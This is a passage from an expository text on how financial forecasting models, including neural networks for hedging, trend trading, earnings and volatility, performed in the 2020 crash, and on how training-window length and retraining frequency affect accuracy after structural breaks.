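Cohen and colleagues suggest this happened because the correlation between the factors became less stable. Before the pandemic it stayed close to −1, so its value on the day of the trade was a good forecast for the following week. Once the pandemic began, the factors moved much more widely, and the correlation could change before the hedge was next adjusted. The researchers found a similar but smaller reversal after September 2008, even though the training data included that crisis, so a lack of crisis data can't be the whole explanation. Adding March 2020 to the training data might not have helped much, but adjusting the hedge daily did.

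On five days during the crash, the model's two factors could not represent option prices consistently, which had never happened in the training data. Refitting the networks that describe how the factors move would not fix this, although a third factor might.

### Trend trading in 2008 and 2020

Trend-following strategies buy assets that have risen and sell short those that have fallen. In *Trading with the Momentum Transformer*, Wood, Giegerich and colleagues (2021) trained several networks to choose daily positions in 50 futures contracts on commodities, stock indices, bonds and currencies. They used past returns and standard trend measures as inputs, and trained the networks to maximise the Sharpe ratio instead of minimising forecast error. They refitted the networks every five years on an expanding window, beginning with data from 1990 to 1995.

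One of the networks was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a series one day at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier days. Another was a Transformer, which can compare the latest day directly with every earlier day in its input. The network the researchers recommend combines the two designs. The table gives Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

| Strategy | 1995–2020 | 2015–2020 | January–October 2020 |
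|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend rule | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| LSTM | 1.70 | 0.82 | −1.50 |
| Transformer | 1.41 | 1.53 | 3.38 |
| Hybrid | 2.54 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| Hybrid with change-point inputs | 2.62 | 2.00 | 2.47 |

Both the LSTM and the fixed trend rule, which learns nothing from data, were already doing worse before the pandemic. Simple trends had become less profitable, and retraining can't reverse that. During the pandemic, however, the fixed rule's Sharpe ratio hardly changed, while the LSTM's turned negative. The other networks made money after training on the same history, so old data alone can't explain the LSTM's failure.

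The LSTM lost money in the pandemic test mainly because its average gain, which had been about equal to its average loss, fell to 64% of it. Its mistakes coincided with the largest price moves. The share of positive returns was 52.3%, compared with 53.4% in 2015–2020, so a forecaster who monitored only the share of profitable days would have noticed almost no change.

These results are less certain than the large differences suggest. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from nine and a half months has a standard error of about 1.1, so −1.50 is not clearly different from zero. The results are averaged over five training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the market. A cost of 0.015% on each trade would also have reduced the LSTM's Sharpe ratio for 2015–2020 from 0.82 to −0.12.

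The same LSTM design did reasonably well in 2008. Its training data on the five-year schedule ended around 2005, so it did not include the financial crisis. The version that failed in 2020 had been trained on data that included 2008. Training on an earlier crisis was therefore neither necessary for the LSTM to cope with a new one nor enough to ensure that it would.

Wood and colleagues think the difference comes from how long prices had been falling before the worst losses. In 2008 markets fell for months before the worst weeks, so trend measures already pointed down. In 2020 the S&P 500 fell by a third in about five weeks from a record high, then recovered quickly.

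They attribute the Transformer's success to its ability to look back at similar periods. But the plain Transformer received only 63 trading days of input, the same as the LSTM, so it could not have looked up prices from 2008. It may have succeeded because it had direct access to other days in the same quarter.

Better inputs also improved performance without any change to the retraining schedule. When the researchers added estimates of whether and when each market had changed within the past month and the past half-year, the hybrid's Sharpe ratio in the pandemic doubled, from 1.22 to 2.47.

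### Company earnings and banks' own models

Some forecasts barely worsened. Scherrmann and Elsas (2023), in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, predicted US companies' earnings per share with a network that, like an LSTM, reads its inputs in sequence. They trained it on earnings from 1990 to 2010, chose its settings using data from 2010 to 2014, and tested it on data from 2014 to 2021. They describe no refit, so the parameters were about ten years old when the pandemic began.

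The network's median absolute error on annual earnings was 19.0% of actual earnings before 18 February 2020 and 20.6% from then on, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points. The rivals show how large the shock was:

| Forecast | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 19.0% | 20.6% |
| Financial analysts | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| Regression | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Repeat of past earnings | 31.6% | 41.5% |

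Forecasts that repeated past earnings became 10 points less accurate, so earnings changed a great deal. Most of that change reached the network through its inputs, which include the company's last 20 quarterly reports and the latest quarter's movements in its share price and the VIX. Annual earnings were also easier to forecast late in the year, when companies had already reported several quarters. Across the whole test, the network's median error was 32.5% for forecasts made in the first quarter and 11.5% for those made in the fourth.

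The 1.5-point increase describes a typical company, and the worst failures could be much larger. A median is insensitive to extreme errors, and Scherrmann and Elsas also removed the largest and smallest 5% of errors and companies with share prices below $5. Their pandemic period runs to the end of 2021, so it mixes the shutdowns with the recovery.

About 35% of the 26 banks surveyed for the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their models. The survey took place in August 2020, and the 26 banks held around 88% of UK bank assets.

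The percentage is a share of banks, so a bank with one slightly damaged model counts the same as a bank with dozens of useless ones. The answers distinguish small effects from large ones but include no error figures, and the Bank of England notes that they don't show how much the affected models matter to a bank's finances. Many of these models, such as those that detect money laundering, have nothing to do with markets.

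A survey can't establish whether forecasts got worse because conditions were harder to predict or because the models' parameters were out of date. It also can't establish whether retraining fixed the problem. A model could have been unsound even if no bank complained about it, because banks could not yet fully score forecasts of loan defaults over a year.

### Order-book forecasts on new data

An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a stock at each price. Traders use it to forecast price moves over very short horizons, and researchers have developed many neural networks for the task. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (Prata, Masi and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 of them with a common software framework, LOBCAST. The models classify the coming price trend as up, down or stable.

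Researchers originally tested all these models on the same public data set, which covers five Finnish stocks over ten trading days in June 2010. When Prata and colleagues repeated the test, the best models again did well. The team then tested the models on six US stocks from NASDAQ over ten trading days in July 2021 and another ten in February 2022, when the crisis over Ukraine made markets more volatile. Every model was much less accurate on the US stocks, from the smallest, with about 11,000 parameters, to the largest, with 13 million.

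This result doesn't show that the models had aged, because the market, the stocks and the period all changed at once and the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Each new sample also has its own six training days, which suggests that the researchers refitted the models before testing them. If so, out-of-date parameters did not contribute to the drop.

The NASDAQ stocks may be harder to forecast. Another likely cause is that researchers had spent years selecting designs for their scores on the same ten days of Finnish stock data, and some of those scores were due to luck. Retraining can't correct that, because the fault is in the choice of design. A proper test of ageing would fit a model to the six US stocks in July 2021 and compare it with a refitted copy on the same stocks in February 2022.

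Sirignano and Cont (2018) found far more stability in an earlier study, *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*. They trained one LSTM on the order books of about 500 NASDAQ stocks to predict whether a stock's next price change would be up or down, usually between a fraction of a second and a few seconds ahead. They usually tested it on the three months after the training period, but its accuracy remained stable even a year out of sample. The network also worked on stocks outside the training data, and it beat separate models fitted to each stock.

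A plausible reason for this stability is that the relationship depends largely on how an exchange matches orders, and those rules rarely change. If buyers want many more shares at the current price than sellers are offering, the sell offers will probably run out first and the price will rise. By contrast, a pattern in monthly returns depends on what investors know and believe.

The amount of data may matter too. The Finnish data set contains about 394,000 observations from five companies, while Sirignano and Cont had billions of orders and trades from a wide range of industries. A network trained on hundreds of stocks is less able to fit patterns specific to a few of them. But the two studies also differ in what they forecast and how they score it, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the broader training data contributed. Sirignano and Cont's study also dates from 2018, so it provides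 no evidence about March 2020.

### Why fund losses are weak evidence about forecasts

The return of a quantitative fund, which trades on computer models, depends on several things besides the models' forecasts. A loss therefore doesn't by itself show that the models have stopped working, although people often claim it does. If a fund's holdings rise or fall by 0.4% for each 1% move in the market, and the market drops by 10%, the fund loses 4% from this exposure alone, whatever its model predicted about individual stocks.

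Suppose also that other funds use similar data and own the same stocks, which is known as crowding. When some of them sell, those stocks fall further than the market, and the fund loses another 3%. Its investors then withdraw money, or its lenders demand more collateral, so it has to sell quickly at poor prices. If that costs another 1%, the total loss is 8%, and none of it requires a change in how the model's inputs relate to the companies' prospects.

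The effect of crowding, when many funds hold similar positions, is the hardest to separate from forecast failure. If these funds are forced to sell, the stocks that the model favoured underperform, so its forecasts score badly for that month. But prices often recover once the forced selling ends, whereas a broken relation does not. In August 2007, many US funds with similar quantitative stock strategies lost heavily over three days, and prices partly reversed on the fourth. The usual explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell quickly. A fund that retrained its model at the end of the third day would have given weight to a pattern that was about to partly reverse.

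To judge the model, an outsider would need its dated forecasts and the returns that followed, with the market's movement removed, but funds seldom publish these. A simulated strategy such as the LSTM's is more informative here because no investors can withdraw and its trades don't move prices. Its profits still depend on position sizes as well as forecasts.

### Which forecasters held up

Neither the age of a model's parameters nor whether its training data included an earlier crisis is a good guide to how well it performed in the pandemic.

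| Forecaster | Fitting data ended | Data included 2008 | Result in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings network (Scherrmann and Elsas) | 2010 | Yes | Median error rose by 1.5 points |
| LSTM trend strategy (Wood and colleagues) | Around 2015 or later | Yes | Sharpe ratio of −1.50 |
| Neural option hedge (Cohen and colleagues) | 2018 | Yes | Learned correlation helped daily hedges but hurt weekly ones |
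| DeepVol (Moreno-Pino and Zohren) | 2019 | No | Large errors, but smaller than its rivals' on most measures |

These cases divide more clearly by whether new information reached the model in time for the forecast it had to make. The earnings network received new company reports during the year it was forecasting. DeepVol received each day's turbulence before it forecast the next day's. The option hedge worked when it needed a correlation for one day but failed when it needed one for a week in which the correlation was changing. The LSTM handled the slow decline of 2008 but not a crash and recovery within months.

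How a model performs in a crisis also depends on its target. A model with fixed parameters can follow volatility and earnings through its inputs, but even a recently fitted trend strategy loses money when the trend reverses. The LSTM's failure is therefore the least surprising of the four, although the Transformer's success on the same futures shows that the target alone doesn't determine whether a model fails.

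These explanations are tentative because they rest on one crisis and four different tasks. If they are right, a large error in the first weeks of a crisis is not, by itself, a reason to expect much from retraining. The Heston hedge had new parameters every day in March 2020, and its errors still jumped along with those of the other models.

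## Choosing how much past data to train on

A forecaster who retrains a model after a structural break has to choose how much past data to include. Training only on a few weeks or months of data from after the break leaves a large estimation error. Adding older data reduces this error but biases the parameters towards their old values, because the older data reflect a relation that no longer holds.

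### Why data from before a break can help

Pesaran and Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) that a forecaster can often lower the expected squared error by including some data from before the break. The simplest case is a forecast of an average, such as the average monthly return on a stock index. Suppose this average shifts by $\delta$ at the break, while the noise variance stays at $\sigma^2$. The forecast is the mean of the last $n_1$ observations before the break and all $n_2$ observations after it.

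Old observations make up a share $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$ of the data, and each is wrong by $\delta$ on average. The estimate is therefore wrong by that share times $\delta$, which is its bias. Averaging cancels much of the noise and leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/(n_1+n_2)$. The expected squared error, not counting the unavoidable noise in the next outcome, is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2} + \left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\delta^2$$

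If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $n_2 = 20$, the mean of the post-break data has no bias, and its error is 1/20, or 0.050. With unlimited old data, the estimate equals the old average, which has no variance but a bias of 0.2, so its error is 0.2², or 0.040. The old average is therefore a better forecast than the mean of the 20 new observations, despite its bias.

A mixture does better than either. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best share of old data:

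$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,n_2\,\delta^2}$$

In the example, this is 62.5%, or about 33 old observations with the 20 new ones, which reduces the error to 0.034. If the formula gives more than 100%, the forecaster should use all the old data. The table shows how the answer changes as new data arrive.

| New observations | Error, new data only | Error, unlimited old data | Error, best mix | Old observations in best mix |
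|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.040 | All |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 33 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 14 |

Training on post-break data alone beats training on an unlimited history once $\sigma^2/n_2$ falls below $\delta^2$, which here takes more than 25 new observations. With 50, the best mix of old and new data is only slightly better than the new data alone.

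The threshold depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise. Suppose a stock index has monthly returns with a standard deviation of 5%, and its average return changes by 0.25 percentage points a month, or about 3 points a year. Then $\delta$ is only 0.05 standard deviations, and it takes 400 months, or 33 years, of new data to get a better estimate than a long history gives. The level of volatility can shift by more than one standard deviation of its daily noise, and then a single post-break observation gives a better estimate than the entire old history.

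In Pesaran and Timmermann's theory, it is better to use more old data when the shift is small, when new observations are few, and when the noise increases at the break. If the noise variance in the example rises from 1 to 4 at the break, the error from 20 new observations is 0.20 instead of 0.050, and it takes more than 100 new observations to give a smaller error than an unlimited history. Turbulence in a crisis is therefore, on its own, a reason to keep calm data from before the crisis. The effect reverses when the crisis ends, because the turbulent observations add noise to estimates for the calm period.

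A regression with many inputs also needs more data. With $k$ coefficients, the estimation error is roughly $k$ times as large as with one. For the same total shift, a model with ten coefficients therefore needs about 250 new observations, instead of 25, before training on them alone beats training on an unlimited history. The best window thus depends on the size of the model, and a later section covers choosing the two together.

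The theory assumes that the inputs are unrelated to the noise in every period. This is not true of models such as HAR, whose inputs are past values of the outcome. Pesaran and Timmermann used simulations for a model of that type, and these also showed that old data can help.

### Five rules for choosing the data

The formula for the best mix requires the date and size of the break, and forecasters seldom know either. They use simpler rules instead:

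- Post-break only: estimate the date of the last break with a statistical test and discard everything before it.
- Rolling window: keep a fixed number of the most recent observations.
- Expanding window: keep everything.
- Down-weighting: keep everything, but multiply an observation's weight by a number $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each period of its age.
- Window averaging: fit the same model on many windows that all end today, and average their forecasts.

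The next table shows the expected error, defined as before, of these rules in forecasting an average for three sizes of shift. Each case has 80 observations before the break, 20 after it and a noise variance of 1.

| Rule | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 observations (post-break only) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Rolling window of 50 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.380 |
| Expanding window (all 100) | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.650 |
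| Down-weighting, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.152 |
| Average of all windows from 5 to 100 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.270 |

The expanding window is best if nothing has changed, window averaging for the small shift, and post-break data for the large one. The rolling window of 50 does well with the small shift only because 50 happens to be close to the best length of 53.

A rolling window also takes a long time to drop old data. In the earlier example of a break in March 2020, the five-year rolling window contains some pre-break data until early 2025. At the end of 2020, both the rolling window and the expanding window still consist mostly of pre-break data. With monthly data and a shift of 0.2, the error is 0.044 for the rolling window and 0.043 for the expanding one, so the rolling window has no advantage yet.

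Down-weighting avoids this sudden cut-off, but it limits how much data the forecaster can effectively use. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an observation from 20 periods ago has 36% of the newest observation's weight, and the estimate is as noisy as an average of 39 equally weighted observations, no matter how long the history is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this number rises to 199, but the model adapts more slowly.

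Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, explain why averaging forecasts over windows does well. Every window includes the newest observations but only the longest includes the oldest, so averaging reduces the weight of old data gradually, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened. In the example, each of the last five observations gets about 3.2% of the total weight and the oldest gets 0.01%, whereas an expanding window gives every observation 1%. Pesaran and Pick prove that after a shift in the mean, the averaged forecast always has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window. Its variance is usually higher, which is why it does worse than the expanding window when there has been no shift.

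*Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) studies a simpler version that combines forecasts from one expanding and one rolling window. In simulations and several real examples, the combination was often more accurate than either window alone.

### The cost of not knowing the break date

The first row of the table applies when the forecaster knows the date of the break. Pesaran and Pick studied what happens when the date has to be estimated. For each setting, they generated 10,000 artificial series of 100 observations, used a standard statistical test to look for up to three breaks, and forecast from the data after the last break detected.

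With a shift of 0.2 and 20 observations after the break, the test-based method's error was 0.140 higher than that of window averaging. Its error was therefore about 0.17, more than three times the 0.050 it would be if the break date were known. This is probably because a wrong date can leave only a few observations for the estimate. In these simulations, the test-based method beat window averaging only when the shift was as large as the standard deviation of the noise, and most shifts in average returns are far smaller.

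Pesaran and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion using 5,000 artificial series per setting. One of their methods estimates the date and size of the break, then calculates the best amount of old data to include. Errors in those estimates affected the choice of window, so the method usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, although in theory it should do better. When a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the estimated date was observation 62 on average, so the post-break window included some data from before the break. This did little harm because, in theory, some old data should be included when new data are scarce.

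They also tested cross-validation, which doesn't need a break date. It holds back the most recent observations, a quarter of the sample in their simulations, and chooses the start date for the training data that would have given the best forecasts of them. This worked well for many breaks, but it has a weakness soon after one. If a forecaster holds back 25 months and the break happened 5 months ago, 20 of the 25 test forecasts are for months before the break, so the method mostly selects the window that suited the old regime. Holding back fewer months would reduce this problem but make the choice noisier.

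In the same simulations, a simple average of forecasts from different training windows did particularly well when the shift was small and hard to detect. Testing for a break and training only on later data did well when the shift was large, but poorly when only the noise changed. An expanding window was generally best when only the noise changed.

In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) measured how much accuracy each rule loses if no break occurs. They simulated forecasts over 50 periods, with a possible shift in the model's constant term after the first ten, and compared the typical errors with those of an expanding window. A 20-period rolling window had errors 9% larger when there was no shift, but 32% smaller after a shift of 1.6. Averaging forecasts over all windows made errors only 1% larger when there was no shift, and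 21% smaller after the same shift. Down-weighting with $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9 was the riskiest choice, with errors 25% larger when there was no shift.

Evidence from economic data also counts against fixed rolling windows. In *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, Clark and McCracken (2007) compared many ways of handling breaks when forecasting US output, prices and interest rates. Clark and McCracken later wrote, in a discussion of such comparisons quoted by Eklund and colleagues, that fixed rolling windows and down-weighting older data "consistently rank among the worst". The best methods included averaging across models and pulling coefficients towards preset values.

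The simulations suggest that this ranking arises because a fixed rolling window adds estimation error in every period, including the long stretches without a break, and because the length that suits one series may be wrong for another. But the ranking may not fully carry over to financial data. Economic series are often quarterly, so a ten-year window contains only 40 observations, compared with about 2,500 for daily returns. With that much data, dropping older observations adds much less estimation error, at least for a simple model.

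### Choosing the length of a rolling window

Relations in markets can also drift gradually, and then no single date separates useful data from misleading data. Suppose the average changes by $d$ in every period. The mean of the last $R$ observations lags about $R/2$ periods behind, so its bias is about $dR/2$ and its expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{d^2R^2}{4}$$

The expected squared forecast error is smallest when the training window has $R = (2\sigma^2/d^2)^{1/3}$ observations, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ is the drift per period. With $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the best window has 27 observations. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long.

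Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove the corresponding result for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. If a given total change is spread over a sample of $T$ observations, the best window length grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. This alone doesn't tell a forecaster which window to use, because the multiplier depends on the unknown speed of the drift. They therefore propose a procedure:

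1. Test whether the coefficients have changed. If the test finds no change, use all the data.
2. If it finds one, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation. On that window, fit a version of the model in which every coefficient follows a straight line over time, and take the values at today's date.
3. Fit the ordinary model, with constant coefficients, on each candidate window and calculate its forecast for today's inputs.
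4. Use the window whose forecast is closest to that of the preliminary model.

The preliminary model can follow a steady drift with little lag because its coefficients can trend over time. Estimating those trends makes its forecasts noisier, and Inoue and colleagues use the model only as a reference for choosing the window.

On US data, the procedure for choosing the window tended to improve on conventional window choices, more so for output growth than for inflation. Inoue and colleagues found that the coefficients were more likely to vary over time in the models for output growth, so adapting the window could help more there.

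The procedure is better suited to drift than to a sudden crash. Its theory assumes that coefficients change smoothly, and in the first weeks after a break the preliminary model would rely mostly on data from before the break. The procedure performed well in simulations of several types of structural change, but like any procedure, it cannot estimate a new relation until post-break data are available.

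### Expanding and rolling windows in finance

Window length makes little difference to forecasts of average returns unless the window is very short. Pesaran and Pick forecast the weekly returns of 20 stock index futures by estimating the average return, using data ending in November 2008. They measured the root mean squared error, averaged over the 20 indices, relative to that of forecasts using only the data after the last detected break.

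| Rule | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Data after last detected break | 1.000 |
| Rolling window, 15 weeks | 0.987 |
| Rolling window, 85 weeks | 0.968 |
| Rolling window, 156 weeks | 0.971 |
| Expanding window | 0.970 |
| Window averaging within 156 weeks | 0.968 |
| Window averaging within all data | 0.969 |

Window averaging beat the post-break method by a statistically significant margin in 8 or 9 of the 20 series, depending on the version, but did not significantly beat the expanding window in any. The main lesson is to avoid estimating an average return from very few weeks, whether because the window is 15 weeks long or because a test has found a recent break. The other rules differ in error by at most 0.3%.

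Long histories have a clearer advantage in stock selection. In the comparison of more than a thousand model designs described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained models on 207 predictors of US stock returns. Each month, a portfolio bought the 10% of about 2,000 stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest. Expanding-window models earned 0.20% more a month (about 2.4% a year) than rolling-window models, according to Quantpedia's summary of the study, *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*.

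This is an average over 1987 to 2021 and over many combinations of the other design choices, so it doesn't depend on a single model that happened to do well. But the returns are before trading costs, as noted in *Better by design*, a summary by Robeco, the asset manager that employs one of the researchers. A rolling window of a different length could have narrowed or widened the gap.

Flexible models appear to benefit most from long histories. Chen and colleagues found that nonlinear models significantly outperformed linear ones only under certain design choices, including an expanding window. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) reports a similar pattern for S&P 500 options. Neural networks were more stable with expanding windows than with rolling ones, but expanding windows could be slower to adapt to market shifts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect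 of window length, because the range of available options grew after the mid-2000s and the older data therefore cover a narrower range.

The case for short windows comes from the 2020 crash. In *DMS, AE, DAA*, Yang and Lucas (2022) forecast US stock index returns with simple linear models whose inputs included past returns, Treasury yields and VIX futures prices. They fitted each model separately on the last 22, 44, 63, 126 and 252 trading days. Each day, they used the combination of model and window with the smallest errors over the previous 100 days, optionally giving recent errors more weight.

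For two-day returns on the NASDAQ-100, the method selected the 22-day window throughout the most volatile part of the crash. Once the market had settled, it tended to select 126 or 252 days. Yang and Lucas conclude that old data can be less relevant during a major regime change, while larger samples give more stable estimates afterwards.

This is one example, and the researchers chose its settings after the event. The 22-day window was the shortest available, so the example can't show whether a shorter one would have done better. They also don't report how much more accurate the forecasts were than those from a fixed 252-day window. In a broader trading test from late 2015 to 2021, their adaptive strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, against −0.01 for fixed models. But the adaptive method switches models as well as windows, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of window length.

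Testing several windows also makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) retests the random-feature strategy of Kelly, Malamud and Zhou with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. A measure of the strategy's ability to time the market was significant at the 5% level only with 120 months and light regularisation, and it was not significant in either period when the sample was split at 1975. Because the paper tested three windows and many levels of regularisation, this one result is weak evidence that 120 months is the right length.

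### Why a long window and a 22-day window can both be right

The evidence from stock selection and from the 2020 crash fits the same formula. A long training window gives better forecasts than a short one when the shift is small relative to the estimation error, and worse forecasts when the shift is large.

In stock selection, estimation error is large because the models have 207 inputs and the signal is weak. The bias from old data may also do little harm, because Chen and colleagues judged their models by the returns of portfolios built from rankings. With a single predictor, an outdated coefficient ranks stocks the same way as a current one if its sign is still right.

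Yang and Lucas's models have only a few coefficients, so 22 days of data can estimate them more reliably than they could a larger model. During the crash, the relations between the models' inputs and returns may have changed so much that including a year of older data made the forecasts worse. Higher volatility alone wouldn't justify the short window, since extra noise after a break makes old data more valuable. If 22 days was the right choice, the coefficients must have shifted enough to outweigh the extra noise. The choice may also have been partly chance, because it was based on only a few weeks of crash data.

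The periods differ as well. Chen and colleagues' test covers 420 months, most of them outside any crisis. If a rolling window earned 1% more than an expanding one in each of 20 crisis months but 0.26% less in each of the other 400, the expanding window would still be ahead by an average of 0.20% a month. Expanding windows can therefore do better on average over the long run even if short windows do much better during a crash.

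To benefit from both short and long windows, a forecaster would have to switch between them at the right time. Capponi and colleagues let their method choose among six windows: 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months, and the full history. But any method that selects windows by their past errors will react late, because a short window has to outperform for a while before the method selects it. The method may then keep the short window for too long.

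A model trained only on very recent data can be badly wrong when the market turns, as it did in 2020. The S&P 500 reached its low on 23 March. A forecaster who estimated the average daily return from the previous 22 trading days would have predicted a further fall of nearly 2% a day, just as the market began to recover.

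## Choosing how often to retrain, and how much it recovers

Many forecasters retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every day, month or year. The accuracy this recovers after a structural break depends on the schedule and, usually more, on the length of the training window.

### How fast old data leave the window

Suppose again that the model forecasts an average, which shifts by $\delta$ at the break. After $n$ months, a rolling window of $w$ months still holds a share $(w-n)/w$ of old data, so a model fitted on it is wrong by that share of $\delta$. A frozen model is wrong by the whole of $\delta$. The refit therefore removes this fraction of the squared bias:

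$$1 - \left(\frac{w-n}{w}\right)^2$$

For an expanding window that held $m$ months of data at the break, the old share is $m/(m+n)$ instead.

| Months since the break | 24-month window | 60-month window | Expanding window, 240 months at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 | 44% | 19% | 5% |
| 12 | 75% | 36% | 9% |
| 24 | 100% | 64% | 17% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 36% |

Retraining every month for five years on the expanding window recovers only about a third of the loss. The table leaves out estimation error, which can cancel the advantage of short windows. A model of 12-month returns recovers even more slowly, because each outcome is known only a year after the forecast.

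Recovery can be faster when the break changes a regression coefficient and also makes the inputs more volatile, because extreme inputs have more influence on the fitted slope. If the input's variance quadruples after the break, 12 new months count as much as 48 old ones. Refitting on that 60-month window gives the old relation a weight of one half and removes 75% of the squared bias, compared with four fifths and 36% if the variance had not changed.

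### What a more frequent schedule adds

The next table shows the average share of squared bias that each schedule removes in the first and second years after a break. It assumes the last refit took place just before the break, which is the worst case for a yearly schedule.

| Schedule | 24-month window, year 1 | 24-month window, year 2 | 60-month window, year 1 | 60-month window, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
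| Monthly | 39% | 91% | 17% | 49% |
| Quarterly | 32% | 88% | 14% | 47% |
| Yearly | 0% | 75% | 0% | 36% |

With a 60-month window, refitting monthly instead of quarterly adds only three percentage points in the first year. Shortening the window to 24 months and still refitting quarterly adds 18.

The formula implies that each period of delay in refitting causes a loss of at most $2/w$ of the squared bias. A quarterly schedule uses data that are on average one month older than a monthly schedule, so with a 60-month window the loss is at most 2/60, or 3.3%, of the squared bias. A forecaster can use this bound to judge whether refitting more often is worthwhile.

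These gains assume that the break lasts. Suppose instead that the average shifts for 12 months and then returns to its old value. With monthly refits on a 60-month window, the refitted model's gains over the frozen one during those 12 months total about $2.1\,\delta^2$. But the 12 unusual months then stay in the window for another four years, making the refitted model wrong by a fifth of $\delta$ while the frozen model is right again. These later losses also total about $2.1\,\delta^2$, so retraining produces no net gain.

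### Do volatility models need daily refits?

Audrino and Chassot reached a very different conclusion about HAR, the four-parameter volatility model. They fitted it to 1,445 US stocks using many combinations of window length and refitting schedule, and measured the errors from 2016 to 2021. They report that accuracy fell substantially when they refitted the model less often than daily, even every two or five days. Window length mattered less, and the best windows were roughly two and a half to four years.

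They then compared HAR, refitted daily on the last 630 trading days, with machine learning models from January 2022 to November 2023. The table shows average errors for the versions that use only past volatility. The QLIKE loss penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high.

| Model | Refitted | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | Daily | 0.425 | 0.333 |
| HAR, weighted fit | Daily | 0.432 | 0.314 |
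| Lasso | Never | 0.432 | 0.341 |
| Random forest | Never | 0.451 | 0.350 |
| Boosted trees | Never | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Neural network | Never | 0.559 | 0.477 |

HAR did best on both measures, but the comparison was unequal. The researchers fitted the machine learning models once, on data from 2016 to 2020, and used 2021 to choose their settings. By the end of the test, these models' training data were almost three years old. HAR could have done better because it is a better model, because its parameters were more up to date, or both.

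The difference was due to computing time. Refitting HAR 460 times took 1.8 seconds per stock, while fitting and tuning the neural network once took 24.5 seconds. Repeating that every day for every stock would have taken about 190 days on the same computer. Refitting without choosing new settings each time would have taken much less time, and a monthly schedule even less.

The sharp loss of accuracy from skipping a few days is hard to explain by out-of-date parameters. Refitting every five days instead of daily makes the parameters two days older on average. By the rule above, this raises the error by at most 4/630, or 0.6%, of the squared bias after a break, and by nothing if there has been no break. Even an extreme day has limited influence. A day whose input is five standard deviations from its mean affects the slope as much as 25 typical days, which is about 4% of the total weight in a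 630-day window.

The lasso results also suggest that old parameters did little harm. Lasso is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and here its inputs were the volatility on each of the past 100 days. Its parameters were one to three years old during the test, yet its squared error was only 1.6% higher than the ordinary HAR model's and equal to the weighted version's. If parameters a few days old did serious harm, the lasso should have done much worse.

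The timing of the errors supports the same conclusion. Audrino and Chassot report that the differences between models were consistent across the whole test period, whereas ageing should make a frozen model fall further behind as the test goes on. The exception was the machine learning models that also used the VIX. They fell behind over time in the full sample, but not among the large companies in the Dow Jones or Nasdaq-100 indices.

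In an earlier study, *Volatility forecasting with machine learning and intraday commonality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) forecast the volatility of about 100 stocks and refitted their models once a year to save computing time. To check whether the yearly schedule mattered, they also refitted a version of HAR weekly and monthly.

| Schedule | Squared error, next day | QLIKE, next day |
|---|---|---|
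| Weekly | 0.267 | 0.188 |
| Monthly | 0.267 | 0.189 |
| Yearly | 0.269 | 0.190 |

Yearly refits increased the error by about 1%. For forecasts 10, 30 and 65 minutes ahead, the three schedules had the same squared error to three decimal places. These results don't support Audrino and Chassot's argument that the yearly schedule severely handicapped HAR in that study. Zhang and colleagues did not test daily refits, so those could still be much more accurate than weekly ones. That would be surprising, though, since year-old parameters were hardly worse than week-old ones.

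A more plausible explanation is that the forecasts between refits used old inputs as well as old parameters. Audrino and Chassot don't describe how they made those forecasts. If they refitted the model every five days and forecast all of the next five days from the refit date, a longer gap between refits would have meant forecasting further ahead, which is much harder however recent the parameters are.

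A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a fraction $\phi$ of today's deviation from average volatility carries over to tomorrow, and that each day's new shock has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a forecast $h$ days ahead is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \phi^2 + \phi^4 + \dots + \phi^{2(h-1)}\right)$$

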